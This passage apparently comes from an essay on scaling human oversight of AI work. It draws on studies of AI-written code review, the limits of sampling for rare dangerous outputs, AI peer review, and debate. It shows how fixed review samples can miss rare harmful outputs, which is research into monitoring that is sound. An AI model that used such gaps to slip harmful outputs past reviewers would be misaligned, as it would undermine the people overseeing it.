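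| Pull requests | Share before | Share at the end | Growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more code than before, but mostly by approving it without comment. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the study. If that is roughly how much careful reviewing each person had time for, AI did not increase that amount.

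The clearest drawback was delay, with AI-written changes taking about 20% longer from their first human review to merging, after allowing for their size. On the measures available, unreviewed work did not pile up and careless reviews did not let more bad code through, as would be expected in a simple bottleneck. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature.

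Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. The damage may also not show up in these measures, which, as He and colleagues note, miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled the safer changes as AI-written more often. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

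As output grew, the company accepted less human review per unit of output instead of increasing review hours in proportion. A developer supervising AI systems could do the same. But a fixed sample large enough to measure an average error rate is too small to catch rare, dangerous outputs reliably. If ten outputs in a million are dangerous, a random sample of 1,825 has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. Checking every output would require either a great many people or a validated automated reviewer.

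Each item may also take longer to review. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful research. This helped them notice weak papers quickly, but it no longer works now that AI can write well about anything. The paper contains no data, but judges who rely on fluent writing to decide where to look harder could have the same problem. Kostakos expects AI systems to end up writing both the papers and the reviews.

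At present, AI reviews mostly supplement human ones. The AAAI-26 conference tried them alongside its usual reviews and surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said the AI reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, so the others spent time reading AI reviews that did not change their view.

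### Experts who notice different things

Much of the work that developers will want to supervise has no answer key, even in principle. A research paper, for example, can be correct but unimportant, or original but poorly argued. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3.4% of their criticisms, while AI reviewers overlapped with each other on 20.9%. A panel of AI reviewers therefore provides less variety for the same number of reviews.

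Two reviewers can find different real faults in the same paper, so low overlap does not mean that they contradicted each other. When overlap is low, a third reviewer mostly adds new points, whereas a third judge on a question with a right answer can correct a careless mistake by one of the first two. If three reviewers each raise ten points and each pair shares 3.4% of them, an editor gets about 29 different points. Considering them at five minutes each (an invented figure) would take nearly two and a half hours, on top of the time spent on the three reviews.

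Adding votes doesn't help much when experts apply different standards. Suppose 55% of the experts in a field would accept a paper. A randomly chosen panel of three would accept it 57% of the time, and a panel of seven 61%. More than doubling the labour makes the verdict only slightly less dependent on who was chosen. Even a very large panel would only show what most experts think, and they could be wrong.

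The referees in First Proof agreed much more often, probably because they had a narrower question, which was mainly whether a proof was correct. Abouzaid and colleagues also gave them a test for borderline cases. An error was minor if the referee was confident that another specialist could fix it without anyone checking the correction. On several problems, all three referees gave a proof the same rating. They still differed when a gap was hard to assess, and in one case they debated whether a proof needed major revisions or should be rejected.

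Debate might reduce disagreement in a similar way. The 3.4% figure describes which faults reviewers notice on their own, whereas in a debate every judge considers the objection the critic has raised. The judges then answer the same question, so extra votes can correct mistakes again. Nobody has shown that this works for open-ended research, where a paper may have several serious weaknesses and its value depends on how they weigh against its strengths. A developer could give judges fixed criteria for weighing them, but experts would have to write the criteria, and they may disagree about those too.
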